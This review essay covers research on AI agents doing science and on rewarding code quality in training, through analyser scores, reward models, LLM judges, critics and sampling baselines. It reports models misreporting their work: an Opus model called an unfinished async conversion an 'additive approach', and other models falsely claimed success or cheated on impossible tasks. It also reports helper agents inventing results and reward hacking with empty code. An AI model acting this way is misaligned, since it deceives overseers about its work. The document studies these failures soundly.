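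The agents did badly at choosing datasets broad enough to support their conclusions, which is much harder to check than whether an experiment runs or a document compiles. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents tested them on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on them quickly. The detector agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. With 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

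Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer might be useful for training, but both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether it would recognise a good one.

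Missing checks don't explain every failure. Both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, although a program could have checked the page count instantly. Both agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could look up the balance at any time. They seem to have lost track of some instructions during the long runs.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when experiments didn't support them, although seven of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to cherry-pick results. Some collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking, because negative results are easier to defend. The logs aren't enough to determine whether training taught the agents to settle early.

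Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would fail on two in a row a quarter of the time. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same problems, but this only tested a second model on the same question. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. No human researcher attempted the questions in six days, and the original authors had spent months on their own work.

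Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced the design or the interpretation. The results fit the pattern found in code, since a similar agent had earlier built and released an iPhone app without trouble, but they don't show that training caused the pattern. Research judgement may be harder to learn than engineering, whatever reward is used in training.

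### A practitioner's report

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes his experience of working mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gives detailed examples but no systematic counts or comparison group.

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something to finish. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

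He also describes a model that ran a script to set up some computers, got error messages, but reported that the job was done. On certain kinds of very hard tasks, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. Models tended to skip the parts of a job that were difficult and hard to check, and to write narrow unit tests that were likely to pass rather than tests of whether the whole program worked.

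He suspects that the behavior he observed arose because developers trained the models on tasks that graders could not check properly, and so rewarded work that only looked complete. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking". This explanation is an inference, since he could not see Anthropic's training, and he accepts that in many of his examples it is unclear to what extent the model was unable to do better. He also expects these problems to be less common in ordinary use, because he often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on tasks at the limit of their abilities.

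Greenblatt's account only partly matches the two research projects. Agents stopped early in both projects, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents did not oversell their results in the way he describes. Those agents used a later model, and the researchers told the lead agent to double-check its helpers' work. The lead agent caught five cases of helpers inventing or misrepresenting results. Greenblatt also found that extra reviewers and specially written instructions helped, solving roughly 80 per cent of one problem and half of another.

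He estimated about a 70 per cent chance that the exact behaviours he saw would become much rarer within a year. He thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks that even experts find hard to judge.

An employee of an AI company replied to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, accepting the observations and concluding that such behaviour was more common than they had thought. But they attributed it to learned habits, not to a strategy of deceiving people. Models generally admit to these failings when asked, which makes the failings easier to detect and measure than deliberate deception. Greenblatt agreed with much of this.

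Another commenter, Wei Dai, distinguished between an AI that doesn't try hard and one that tries but isn't good enough. He suggested that the second could be the more serious problem, because people are already noticing when AIs don't try hard, while honest mistakes on hard problems may look right to everyone, including the AI.

The model that left the conversion unfinished could identify what was missing as soon as Greenblatt asked, so it apparently had the knowledge and didn't use it. The research agents didn't design better experiments even after explicit criticism, which looks more like a lack of ability. A better reward might quickly change how a model uses skills it already has, but teaching it new ones would probably take longer.

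### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider what could happen if AI agents took over alignment research. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and they argue that such agents could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments of whether a new AI system is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. The core of the argument has three premises:

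1. Alignment research includes tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge wrongly in systematic ways. One is deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a system's behaviour in the world. Another is combining pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions.
2. Training on human approval makes work look correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
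3. Experience will not expose these errors in time, because people might discover them only after releasing a dangerous system.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what the second premise implies. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in 1,000 pieces of work. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, and training removes the same share of each type. The last row also assumes that half of the obvious errors that training removes come back as subtle ones.

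| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors that reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 26 |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| After training, with the side effect | 8 | 54 | 49 |

Without the side effect, reviewers miss about two-thirds of the remaining errors, up from a quarter, so the errors are concentrated where Bowkis and colleagues expect them. But reviewers miss fewer errors in total, so people can rely on the work more than before, unless reviewers become careless because they find so little. The danger is much greater if training also disguises mistakes that the model can't avoid. The number of missed errors then nearly doubles, even though the model makes fewer errors overall.

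In Wen and colleagues' experiments, raters approved more wrong answers after the models were trained, while correctness barely rose. These experiments are closer to the last row, and they support the second premise in the case of training on hurried judgements. The effect should be weaker when the reward comes from better checks, and their models that trained on correct answers misled raters far less.

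The first premise has less support in today's research. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. This shows that reviewers are inconsistent, which adding more reviewers could partly average out, but it doesn't show that they all share a blind spot. The experts who rejected the agents' two papers were confident in their verdicts and gave specific reasons.

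Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite AI companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. The companies could count these cases only because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures are evidence that models misreport their work, but not that reviewers would miss it.

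Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so a thousand results that agree could be much weaker evidence than they seem. Two companies' models did fail in similar ways on the detector question, but a single question is very limited evidence.

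### Does bad work correct itself?

The third premise may hold for alignment research but fail elsewhere. One reader who replied to Carlsmith's essay argued that people can evaluate most work by waiting to see whether it fails. When a model deletes a unit test instead of fixing the code, the code still doesn't work, and somebody notices. A company with a poor head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers. In this view, an investor could give an AI $100,000 and, without judging any of its steps, reward it only if it made $1 billion and a year of checks found nothing improper.

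Carlsmith had anticipated part of this argument, noting that rewards that depend on distant results arrive slowly and supply few training examples. The reader replied that people reached the moon without training on moon landings, so a capable AI might not need many examples either. But the reader made an exception for bridges and alignment research, where failure comes late and is catastrophic, and so agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about alignment.

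Maintainability is a harder case for the reader's argument. The reader says nobody would complain about reward hacking if the code worked flawlessly, and the parcel function with six copied branches does work flawlessly until the firm changes its rounding rule. Customers could correct the problem only if somebody noticed the extra work, traced it to the model that wrote the function and chose a different model next time. The developer would then have to find out which part of training to change. Anthropic went from Opus 4.5 to at least Opus 4.8 in well under a year, so by the time a design fault causes trouble, customers may no longer be using the model that wrote the code.

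Some faults are visible much sooner. Programmers read code as well as run it, and the maintainers in METR's study found poor quality in patches that had passed their tests. Code quality also improved between two of the Claude models they reviewed, although nobody outside Anthropic knows whether customer complaints contributed. Self-correction is more plausible for long-winded code or ignored conventions than for a function that silently returns a price of zero for an unknown region.

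Greenblatt takes a position between the two. He expects companies to fix the problems that are easy to notice and measure, but doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix the rest. Companies might pay for better grading on the tasks they care about most and leave the grading of other work unchanged. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes AI research and development as "pretty verifiable", because an AI can repeatedly try changes and see whether scores rise. If he is right, companies could automate much of their own research without learning to evaluate work that has no score.

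Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that poor evaluation also holds back research on AI capabilities, because this gives companies a strong reason to improve evaluation. But he warns that the improvements could come too late for alignment research, or might not carry over to its conceptual parts.

Science has long corrected its own mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. Even physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Claims about maintainability can be tested too, but a firm choosing a coding tool is unlikely to pay for the experiments.

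## Experiments that reward quality or help the judge see it

Developers can address poor design before customers notice it, either by putting a measure of quality into the reward or by helping whoever assigns the reward to judge quality better. Both remedies add new information to training, while weakening the reward for passing tests, a remedy that economic theory suggests, does not.

### Analyser scores in the reward

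A static analyser is the cheapest source of a quality score. Robeyns and Aitchison combined several analysers, including Pylint and MyPy, with checks of their own for problems of maintainability, security, performance and reliability. The analysis takes less than a second per answer. Each problem has a weight according to its severity, from 0.5 for a minor note through 1 for a low-severity problem to 10 for a critical one. If W is the sum of these weights, the quality score is

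$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

A program with no findings scores 1, one with a single low-severity finding scores 0.5, and one with ten such findings scores 0.09. Removing the only finding raises the score by 0.5, but removing one of ten raises it by less than 0.01. The score therefore gives a model much more reason to perfect nearly clean code than to improve bad code.

The full reward adds a term for correctness, the share of tests passed, and a term for format, which checks that the answer contains one well-formed block of code:

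$$r = 0.2\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{quality}}$$

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models with this reward, using GRPO, and compared them with copies trained without the quality term. On problems held out of training, the results were:

| Model | Quality score, without → with the term | Correctness, without → with the term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
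| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

OLMo's correctness fell by 8.8 points, although the paper concludes that quality improved without any loss of correctness. The two changes together raised the reward, because the gain in quality added 0.037 and the loss of correctness subtracted only 0.026. The drop in correctness may be partly due to chance, since the whole dataset had only 200 problems.

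A model could learn to raise its analyser score without writing better code. To check, Robeyns and Aitchison showed annotators pairs of programs from the two Qwen models, in random order and without saying which model wrote which. The annotators preferred the program from the model trained with the quality term in 78.6 per cent of 159 comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 71.6 to 84.3).

This is good evidence that the reward improved something people value, but the preferred model also passed more tests, so some of the votes may have been for code that worked better. Some of the improvements were also easy to see. In one published example, the better program has type annotations and leaves out the other program's unused import and unnecessary error handler. The annotators did not try to change any of the code, and they did not judge the Llama or OLMo models.

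### Clean code that does nothing

These weights leave a loophole. A function that does nothing earns 0.7 without passing any tests if the analyser finds no problems in it, while a program that passes every test but has two low-severity findings earns only 0.67. Qwen and Llama evidently did not exploit this, since their correctness rose.

Yao and colleagues saw a similar failure in early experiments that rewarded quality alone. Their model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, because their detector found no faults in them. Other measures can fail in the same way. Kadam cites a case in which practically empty output got a perfect score on the Maintainability Index, an old formula based on a program's length and complexity.

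Yao and colleagues later compared different rewards on the same tasks, again using MyPy to decide which programs were clean.

| Reward | 0.5 billion parameters: passed tests | 0.5 billion: clean | 7 billion: passed tests | 7 billion: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% |
| Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 56.5% | 94.4% |
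| Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 66.7% | 92.3% |

Rewarding quality alone left the smallest model almost unable to solve the tasks, but lowered the largest model's pass rate by only 2.5 points. So a quality-only reward does not always produce trivial code, at least in training runs of this length.

Trained with both rewards, the largest model passed as many tests as when trained on tests alone, and its share of clean programs was six times as high. Other approaches did less well. Asking the starting model for maintainable code raised its share of clean programs to only 23.1 per cent. Training it to imitate clean solutions raised the share to 86.9 per cent but lowered the pass rate to 52.6 per cent.

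These gains are hard to interpret because MyPy supplied both the reward and the final score. A model could add type annotations to the six-branch parcel function and pass MyPy's checks without removing a branch. Yao and colleagues' security results have the same weakness. Models trained with their security detector scored better than models trained on security tests, but the same detector produced the scores.

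### Making quality depend on correctness

Yao and colleagues' combined reward averages the quality score and the share of tests passed. A program that passes every test but has one quality fault therefore earns 0.5, the same as a clean program that passes none. A correctness gate avoids this tie by giving credit for quality only to code that works. Masud and colleagues recommend gating preference scores in the same way, and give the example of Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code passes its tests.

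A simple gated reward might give 0 to a program that fails, 0.5 to one that works and 1 to one that works and is clean. Suppose five of eight parcel functions pass their tests and two of those five are also clean. Under GRPO, the two clean functions get an advantage of +1.44, the other three that work get +0.16, and the failures get −1.12. Unlike a reward for tests alone, this one remains useful once a model has mastered a task, because it still favours the clean functions when all eight pass but only some are clean.

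The gate has to be strict enough to exclude code that doesn't solve the task. One of the five rewards in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) is a Pylint score that counts only if the code parses, meaning its syntax is valid. That requirement alone would not exclude a function that does nothing. Requiring code to pass its tests is stricter, but a function that returns stored answers can still pass if the tests are weak. Kadam points out that such a function counts as correct even though nobody could maintain it.

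A gate also cannot improve the quality measure. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55 per cent of the revisions that passed the checks of CodeQL, a widely used static analyser.

### A reward model for five qualities

An analyser detects only faults that someone has written a rule for, whereas a reward model can learn from examples. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained a family of reward models to score code separately for correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability.

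Much of their data comes from the history of GitHub projects. They looked for commits that changed one file for one purpose, such as making the code easier to read, and treated the later version as the better one. They kept only commits that maintainers had merged and nobody had reverted. Several language models had to agree on the purpose of each commit, and a language model then wrote a request that the code could answer. Including data from programming contests and from programs with deliberately inserted bugs, the dataset has more than 350,000 pairs.

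Training used the Bradley-Terry loss with extra terms. In about two-thirds of the examples, the prompt named a single quality to judge. The trained model can therefore give the same program a high score for correctness and a low one for maintainability, whereas an ordinary reward model would combine them into one number.

Paul and colleagues tested the models on about 8,900 other pairs. For readability and maintainability, their largest model picked the better program 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the best existing reward model. One family of models that grade answers against a written rubric scored only 24 to 27 per cent, worse than guessing. Paul and colleagues suggest that written scores are too coarse. A judge that marks out of five will often give both programs the same mark, and the test probably counted ties as errors.

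Commits are a promising source of data because they show what programmers chose to improve in real projects, sometimes after working with the code for months. But 1,371 of the 1,499 test pairs for readability and maintainability are improvements in style, which may be as small as a better variable name. The researchers also found these pairs by the same method as much of their training data, though in different projects. This gives their models an advantage and may exaggerate how much better they are than the others.

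Accuracy on existing pairs also doesn't show how well a scorer would work as a reward. A scorer that is right 87.6 per cent of the time still makes many mistakes that a model in training could exploit. The model can also produce programs unlike any in the data, and the scorer may overrate some of them.

Paul and colleagues trained separate versions of their model, each on pairs for a single quality, and none matched the full model even on the quality it was trained on. Learning to recognise correct code evidently helps a model recognise maintainable code, though recognising both qualities is easier than writing code that has both.

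### What an LLM judge brings with it

An LLM judge needs no new training data, because developers can write a rubric and ask an existing model to apply it. But the judge has learned from text in which comments, descriptive names and long explanations often accompany good work. Like a human rater, it may give credit for these cues even when the structure is poor. Kadam cites a study in which every judge tested changed its scores after superficial edits, such as renaming variables or adding comments. In another study, the correlation between judges' and people's readability scores was 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python.

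Careful design, such as narrow criteria like FrontierCode's, can reduce the problem. Kadam's own judge used a rubric for readability and maintainability and corrected for length. Its scores for 440 programs had a correlation of 0.79 with his ratings. That is much better, but the models that wrote the programs had not been trained to score well with this judge. Such training might have taught them to produce whatever cues the judge overrated, which could have lowered the correlation.

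Among studies that trained models for readability or maintainability, Kadam counts 16 that used a static analyser, 13 that used another language model as a judge and five that used a reward model, though some used more than one. He found none that controlled for length when using a judge's readability score as the reward. In one project, CodeUltraFeedback, the same GPT-3.5 judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the reported gain is weak evidence that people would find the code easier to maintain.

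### Critics that help raters

Developers can also keep the rater and supply a critique written by another model, which could make maintainability count for more in the reward. In the earlier calculation, the noise in a rater's reading of maintainability had a variance of 9, so a sensible rater gave the reading a weight of one tenth. If a critique cut the variance to 1, the right weight would be one half.

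In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and it caught more bugs than people paid to review the same code. It also reported bugs that did not exist, although people working with the model made fewer such mistakes than the model did alone. A rater can often check a reported bug by running the code. A warning that a function will be difficult to extend is much harder to check, so a confident but mistaken warning of that kind could do more harm.

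Later work on critics has also focused on correctness. Yao and colleagues mention a 2025 project in which Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to write critiques, but the aim was to make programs work rather than to make them maintainable.

Kadam provides some evidence about maintainability, using critics that advise the model writing the code instead of advising a rater. A second copy of the model reviewed each program against a rubric, and the first copy then revised it. Kadam compared this with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n programs and a scorer keeps the one it ranks highest. With four model calls per method, review led to less complex code than best-of-n for two of the four models. The judge preferred the reviewed programs for one model and the best-of-n programs for two. On average, people rated the two methods almost the same.

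Criticism without a reliable check can also make code worse. In one study that Kadam cites, researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o to improve ten secure programs, and after five rounds critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6 per cent.

These experiments tested whether criticism improves a finished program. They do not show whether raters who see a critique would produce better training data on maintainability. To find out, researchers could give critiques to half the raters and test which group's preferences better predict how easily other programmers can change the code.

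### Rewarding the next change

Training could also reward a model for writing programs that are easy to change, without needing a judge to recognise good structure. After the model writes a program, a second agent would try to make a requested change, and the model's reward would depend on whether the changed program passed new tests. With the six-branch parcel function, the second agent would sometimes miss a branch, so the model would receive a lower reward on average for that design.

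This reward could reflect something that code metrics miss. Kadam cites an experiment in which teams of AI agents wrote programs that scored high on the Maintainability Index but lost correctness after the requirements changed. His summary of training methods for readability and maintainability covers data from cleaned-up code, LLM judges and analyser scores, but not rewards based on later changes.

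One difficulty is that a single change provides little evidence about a design. If two versions of a program had the success rates from Patel and colleagues' experiment, 51 and 46 per cent, developers would need to test about 200 independent changes on each version for the better one to show the higher success rate 84 per cent of the time. Training can average over many programs, so it would need fewer changes per program, but every reward would still require at least one extra agent run.

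Developers would also have to choose the changes. A model might learn to prepare for the kinds of change that occur in training, for example by adding options that nobody will use. Code that another agent can change easily may still be hard for people to understand.

### Sampling as the standard of comparison

Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, 124 evaluate ways of training the model. Most of the others change the prompt, give the model extra information, or revise the code after the model has written it, so they offer little direct evidence about rewards. Only 70 studies looked for side effects on other qualities.

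Many techniques also call the model several times, but the studies that propose them compare the result with a single attempt, so the extra attempts alone might explain the improvement. Kadam therefore used best-of-n sampling as the main comparison in his own experiments. His scorer discards programs that fail the example tests in the prompt, then keeps the one with the lowest weighted count of analyser findings.

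The clearest contrast involves an analyser loop, in which the model writes a program, receives up to three of the analysers' findings and revises the code, repeating this for up to four calls in total. The loop keeps a revision only if the example tests still pass and the number of findings falls. The table compares a single program with the results of best-of-4 and of the loop.

| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines: single → best-of-4 → loop | Judge's score out of 5: single → best-of-4 → loop |
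|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 → 15.3 → 7.8 | 4.30 → 4.73 → 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 → 21.8 → 11.3 | 3.55 → 3.92 → 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 → 19.2 → 10.2 | 3.74 → 4.48 → 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 → 20.7 → 10.8 | 3.96 → 4.27 → 3.84 |

The analyser found about half as many issues in the loop's code as in best-of-4's. The judge scored the loop's code lower than best-of-4's on all four models, but higher than a single attempt on three of them. A second judge from another company also preferred best-of-4 on three models. Human ratings also favoured best-of-4, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

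Kadam also trained both Gemma models with GRPO, using a reward that required a program to pass its tests and have no analyser findings. With four attempts per task, the trained models had about a third fewer issues per 1,000 lines than the untrained ones. Complexity did not change significantly on either model, and the judge's score rose significantly on only one, from 4.27 to 4.44. People's ratings rose by 0.07 points out of 5, which was not significant. Few other results show how an analyser reward affects other measures, and here most of the benefit was in the analyser's own count.

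The larger Gemma model's pass rate on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, was also lower after training: 88.3 per cent, compared with 96.1 per cent for one attempt by the untrained model. The model showed no such loss on problems from programming contests held after its original training. Kadam suggests that the model may have seen HumanEval+ problems before, or that a score near 100 per cent has more room to fall than to rise.

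### One success in 66

In a broader test, Kadam ran 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. By point estimates, 51 did better than a single attempt. On the main measure of the quality each technique targeted, only CodeChain beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, and 22 techniques did significantly worse. Chance alone would be expected to make about two techniques do significantly better, so CodeChain's result may be luck.

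The comparison behind the "1 of 66" result was somewhat unfair to the techniques. Best-of-n used an average of 4.19 calls per task, while the typical technique that retrained the model used one, although the typical team of agents used about eight. When Kadam matched the number of calls more closely, 19 techniques beat best-of-n on all their target measures, up from 16, ignoring the margins of error. He also measured maintainability with Pylint, which his best-of-n scorer uses to choose programs. That gives best-of-n an advantage over techniques that make code easier to maintain in ways Pylint does not detect.

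Simple instructions helped even less in his main experiment. Adding a general request for quality raised the number of issues per 1,000 lines for all four models when each made a single attempt. This seems to conflict with the effect of Orlanski and colleagues' anti-slop prompt, but that prompt named specific faults, and their agents were building much larger programs.

The study relies mainly on automated measures, and its only author, Kadam, works at a software company. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the papers, was the main judge and was also one of the models tested. Kadam checked its judgements against a second model and against human ratings, but he and his colleagues gave those ratings. His maintainability measures also include programs that failed their tests, so a short, broken program could look easy to maintain. None of these measures records what happens when somebody changes the code.

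### Cleaner code from stronger models

Kadam found a clearer pattern across thirteen current models. Those that solved more new contest problems also had fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines (a correlation of −0.96) and higher scores from the judge (0.90). On tasks in larger code bases, models that solved more problems wrote less eroded code. Speed hardly improved with capability.

Like the improvement that METR's maintainers saw between Claude models, this is evidence against the idea that models get better at passing tests only by writing messier code, but it doesn't show which part of their training improved the code. For the small programs, the tasks behind the issue counts and the judge's scores included instructions on which quality to aim for, so stronger models may just have followed those instructions better.

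On a separate set of tasks based on Stack Overflow questions, 87.0 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's programs had at least one maintainability issue, compared with 81.7 to 85.7 per cent for the three weaker models in the main experiment. This measure is biased against longer programs, which have more places for an issue to occur. The results for larger code bases are better evidence that quality has improved by default, because the erosion figures come from Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark, whose standard prompt doesn't ask for tidy code.

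### Testing a remedy fairly

To test whether a remedy works, a developer should judge it by a measure it did not optimise and compare it with an alternative that uses the same amount of compute. If the remedy is to train a model on an analyser's score, the alternative is to have the model without this training write several programs, then use the same analyser to choose one. The developer should also count the compute used for training, spread over all the programs the model will write. People could then compare the two methods' programs without knowing which method produced them or, better, try to change the programs.

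Few experiments meet both conditions. Robeyns and Aitchison used human judges, who were independent of the reward, but did not compare their trained model with best-of-n sampling. Yao and colleagues scored maintainability with the same tool they used as a reward. Kadam came closest. He used several independent measures and matched the number of calls, but left training out of the budget.
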